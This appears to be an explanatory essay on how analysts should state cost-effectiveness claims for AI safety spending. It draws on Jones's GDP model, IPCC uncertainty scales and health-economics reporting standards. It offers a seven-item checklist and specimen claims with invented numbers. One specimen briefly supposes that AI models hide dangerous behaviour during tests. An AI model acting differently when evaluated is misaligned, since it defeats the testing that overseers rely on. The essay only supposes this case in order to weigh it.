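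Even when evaluators get unusual access, their findings may not lead to action. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its automated research to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk is low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold has little effect if the company and its reviewers can't agree whether it has been crossed. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, which would make action more likely after a bad result. Lifland supports this, but expects the decisions to remain contested because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

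Complacency is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because no company releases the same model twice, once with a passed test and once without. Yet even a small amount can cancel the test's benefit. If the test catches only 20 percent of dangerous models, this happens once complacency increases the harm from the missed ones by about 6 percent.

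## How to state a cost-effectiveness claim

Many readers see only a sentence or two about an analysis's results. In his abstract, Jones wrote that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified "for most of the scenarios and parameter combinations considered". "Most" meant 65.1 percent of the 10 million runs in his main set.

Other people changed the claim when they shortened it. A column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reported that such spending was justified in "almost every scenario" Jones looked at. That fits the tests in which he changed one input at a time, but in the full set of runs, the best level of spending was zero a third of the time. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, summarised the answer as 1 to 8 percent of GDP. But 1 percent is a cut-off that Jones chose and 8 percent is the average over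 all the runs, so they are not the ends of a range. The post also gives the upper figure as $1.5 trillion a year, although its own figure for 1 percent implies that 8 percent would be $2.3 trillion.

### One claim, five wordings

A defender of sampling would want Jones to also report the ranges of his five inputs and the share of runs with zero spending. Under 2 percent of runs fall between zero and 1 percent of GDP, so using 1 percent as the cut-off instead of zero makes little difference.

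Critics of model structure would want the claim to name the equation's main assumption, that spending can never raise the risk, and they would check the equation first. Once its time units match, the share of runs that favour spending at least 1 percent of GDP falls from 65 percent to roughly 12. If the initial risk can be anything up to 10 percent, the share falls from 86.5 percent to a little under half. (These are recalculations from Jones's published ranges. The same method reproduces his share of runs with zero spending to within a percentage point.)

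Advocates of model averaging would object to the word "most", because a policy can be worthwhile even if it doesn't pay off in most runs. With the time units corrected and a risk of up to 10 percent, spending exactly 1 percent of GDP pays off in only about half the runs, but its average benefit is about twice its average cost. They would report that average, along with the probability they gave to each form of the model.

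Planners in the RAND tradition would state the conditions under which the policy fails. Jones comes close when he explains that the cases with zero spending mostly combine a low risk of extinction with an ineffective way of reducing it. The planners would put numerical limits on both conditions and test other policies, such as spending far less for three years to learn whether money reduces the risk at all.

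Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what evidence supports the value of ξ, the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and would not want a government to act on a guess. DiGiovanni would ask whether the defensible probabilities fall on both sides of the break-even point. If they do, he would decline to rank spending against not spending.

All of them could accept a statement that includes the alternative, each model's result with its range, and the condition under which the choice changes. DiGiovanni would accept it only as a description, because he doubts it could justify a choice. The main disagreement is over whether to add an overall average. An analyst can treat the average as optional and, if it is included, print the weights next to it.

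### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, needs large teams of authors to express doubt in the same way. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them two scales. Likelihood expresses a probability in words, so "likely" means at least 66 percent and "very likely" means at least 90 percent. Confidence is a judgement about how far to trust a finding, not a probability. It has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

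Authors should give the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If they don't understand a process well enough to assign a confidence level, they should describe the evidence and the degree of agreement instead. If an effect could be positive or negative, they should describe the conditions for each.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the form of the model. They tell authors who give a range or a probability to estimate the role of this uncertainty, but don't explain how.

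An author who followed the guidance should not describe Jones's 65.1 percent as either "likely" or "about as likely as not", even though it falls in the range for the second term, just short of the first. There is little evidence on how much spending reduces AI risk, and experts disagree. The author would therefore report limited evidence and low agreement, then describe when spending would help and when it would do harm.

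Readers have trouble with both scales. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. People read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each one expressed. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC had intended. Printing the numbers beside the words raised the share of people who read the terms as intended from 27 to 40 percent, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

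Even IPCC authors mix the likelihood and confidence scales. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked them what range of probabilities they understood by various phrases. They gave wider ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence levels often come from expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. Still, the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop on its methods cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements.

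A cost-effectiveness claim about AI safety should state how much the result could vary if the model is right and, separately, why the model might be wrong. Giving the reason for doubt is more informative than writing "low confidence".

### Reporting rules in health economics

*Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) sets out a 28-item checklist for published health economic evaluations. The checklist covers whether authors wrote an analysis plan, which options they compared and why, why they used a model, and whether others can get a copy of it. Authors must also describe how uncertainty about "analytic judgments, inputs, or projections" affects the findings. No item mentions model structure by name, so an author could satisfy every item after testing little besides the inputs.

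In England, NICE requires companies to describe the relative effects of structural and parameter uncertainty, and to give the probability that the treatment is not worth its cost. They must also justify the model's structure for each decision, even if NICE has accepted the same structure before. A similar rule in AI safety would make analysts defend Carlsmith's six-step chain each time they used it.

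*Model structuring for economic evaluations of new health technologies* (Haji Ali Afzali, Bojke and Karnon) illustrates why structure needs its own rule. An implanted device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms cost $44,900 per quality-adjusted life year if patients kept the survival advantage they had at the end of the trial, and $91,500 if the advantage faded afterwards. A health service willing to pay up to $60,000 per quality-adjusted life year would buy the device only under the first assumption.

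Writing a checklist doesn't ensure that people follow it. Husereau and colleagues cite a sample of 50 articles that referred to the earlier version of their checklist and say that only 42 percent of them used it appropriately. *Under-reporting of Validation Efforts for Health Economic Models Persists* (2025) found that modellers of early breast cancer still report too little about how they checked their models, even though tools for this exist.

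Rules may work better when the reader controls the funding. *Economic evaluations of disease-modifying therapies for spinal muscular atrophy* found more detailed analysis in reports from NICE and its Scottish counterpart than in journal papers, though some of the reports had gaps. Official reports also have more space, which may explain part of the difference. A funder that wants a complete claim should still consider only applications that include one.

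### Seven things to include

A cost-effectiveness claim for AI safety should contain seven things, each of which prevents a particular error.

1. The decision and the alternative. Without an alternative, readers may take a worthwhile project for the best use of the money. Jones compares spending on AI risk with ordinary consumption, which doesn't show whether the same money would do more good against pandemics.
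2. The result of each model, separately. An average of a large benefit and a moderate harm can look like a modest benefit that neither model predicts.
3. The range of results within each model, with the input ranges behind it. Otherwise readers may mistake the gap between two best guesses for the whole uncertainty, or overlook a narrow input range such as Jones's limit of 2 percent on the initial risk.
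4. The chance of backfire. If a claim omits it, the equation may have set it to zero without anyone deciding that it should be zero. An analyst who believes it is zero can write that down and defend it.
5. The break-even probability of the rival model. People can waste months arguing over whether a probability is 5 or 30 percent when the choice changes only at 38, as it does for backfire in Jones's original equation.
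6. What the analyst left out, and which way it would probably push the result. Readers tend to treat a missing effect as zero. A simulation that counts only the days by which Anthropic's pause delays dangerous AI, for instance, omits the alignment work done during the pause.
7. An observation that would change the answer, with a date. This keeps a funder from renewing a grant for years on the strength of an old estimate. The date has to leave enough time to act.

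With two models, the break-even probability takes one line of arithmetic:

break-even probability = gain / (gain + loss)

The gain is how much better the intervention does than the alternative under the favourable model, and the loss is how much worse it does under the rival model. With three or more models there is no single break-even point, so the analyst should give one for each rival that could reverse the choice and state how the remaining probability is divided among the other models.

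### Three specimen claims

The numbers in these examples are invented. Results are average lives saved or lost per million dollars, and each range covers 90 percent of the runs within one model.

> The numbers in this example are invented. A $5 million grant for research on supervising advanced AI competes with malaria nets, which save 200 lives per million dollars. If developers adopt the results and nothing else changes, the research saves 800 lives per million dollars (range 50 to 3,000). If it also speeds up AI development, it causes a net loss of 400 lives per million dollars (range 50 to 1,500). Analysts put the chance of a speedup at 30 percent; if it is above 50 percent, nets are better. The estimate omits effects on future generations, which could raise or lower it. If no leading developer uses the results by 2029, funding should stop.

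> This compute governance example uses invented numbers. A government can spend $50 million on either enforcing a cap on research chips or testing AI models. Testing saves 200 lives per million dollars. The cap saves 1,000 lives per million dollars (range 200 to 4,000) if foreign developers slow down too, but loses 1,000 (range 100 to 5,000) if development moves abroad. Advisers put the chance of development moving abroad at 15 to 60 percent, and testing is better if that chance is above 40 percent. The estimate omits the benefits of AI that the cap would delay, which count against the cap. A 20 percent rise in foreign chip purchases by June 2028 would favour testing.

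In this example with invented numbers, a funder can spend $2 million on new tests of AI models or on helping developers act on existing test results. Helping developers saves 300 lives per million dollars. If models behave the same in tests as in use, new tests save 600 lives per million dollars (range 100 to 2,000). If models hide dangerous behaviour during tests and developers become less careful as a result, new tests lead to 300 deaths per million dollars (range 50 to 1,000). Analysts put the chance of this second case at 20 percent, and new tests are the better choice if it is below 33 percent. The estimate leaves out what other developers could learn from the tests, which would strengthen the case for testing. A dangerous model passing the tests before 2029 would be a reason to reconsider the choice.

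Alignment research breaks even with nets at a 50% chance of helping, because per million dollars it saves 600 more lives than nets if it helps (800 minus 200) and does worse by 600 lives if it harms (400 plus 200). An analyst who wanted to add an average could report 440 lives per million dollars (0.7 × 800 − 0.3 × 400), against 200 for nets.

The claim about compute governance includes no recommendation, because the advisers' estimates fall on both sides of 40 percent. Averaging the estimates would produce a recommendation, but it would depend on which advisers the government happened to ask. The government still learns that it should look for evidence on whether development would move abroad.

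### Hundreds of grants and hurried readers

A funder with 300 applications can't write a full claim for each one. Most applications in one field depend on the same few models, so the funder can write one full claim for each type of project and a single number for each grant. Grants close to the cut-off need their own full claim, since a change of model could move them across it. So do the grants at the top, because the highest estimates are the most likely to be too high (the optimizer's curse). If the 300 applications fall into six types, with 30 near the cut-off and ten at the top, the funder has to write 46 full claims.

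Readers may skip even 80 words, and journalists will cut them, so an analyst can put the condition in the sentence most likely to be quoted. With Jones's other inputs at their baseline values and his time units corrected, that sentence might read, "Spending 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above about 2.5 percent." Someone who repeats it will probably keep the condition, because the sentence is already short. The fishery experiment with scenarios and forecasts suggests that presentation can change a choice, but it didn't test a format like this one. Many people misread the IPCC's terms even with numbers beside them, so a funder should try the format on its own staff before relying on it.

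The most serious objection is that analysts can choose a list of models to suit the answer they want. An analysis plan written in advance would help, but the review of treatments for spinal muscular atrophy found that none of the studies had one. *The CHEERS 2022 Reporting Guidance*, a set of slides on the checklist, also mentions the problem of knowing whether a plan came before the analysis. A dated public copy would settle that, though it wouldn't show that the list of models was fair. Funders could also invite someone who opposes the grant to add a model.

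Reporting break-even probabilities makes it harder to skew a cost-effectiveness claim by adding models. Near-copies of a model shift an equally weighted average, but they don't change the break-even probability between two distinct models. An opponent of the alignment grant might also add an extreme model in which the grant causes 60,000 deaths per million dollars. The break-even probability for that model is about 1 percent, so readers can judge whether the model is likely enough to reject the grant. Break-even probabilities help much less when an analyst leaves out an unfavourable model that nobody else thinks of.

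### When one number is enough

A single number is good enough when the options share a model and differ only in their inputs. If two grants, A and B, face the same probability of catastrophe (p) and the same value at stake (V), both cancel out of the simple formula. Only the share of the risk removed (r) and the cost (C) remain:

benefit per dollar of A / benefit per dollar of B = (r of A / C of A) / (r of B / C of B)

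The funder can rank the two grants without knowing p or V. The ranking holds even if the shared model is wrong, as long as the error multiplies both results by the same factor. This is why a funder could use research years per million dollars to rank undergraduate stipends against a summer course.

A single cost-effectiveness estimate is also enough, without a break-even probability, if every plausible model favours the same option by a wide margin.

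The shortcut fails when the options respond differently to something they share, as the student group and the other programmes did to the discount rate. It also fails when two grants work only in combination, or when only one of them can backfire. A funder also can't use it to set the size of the budget, because p and V no longer cancel when comparing research grants with malaria nets.
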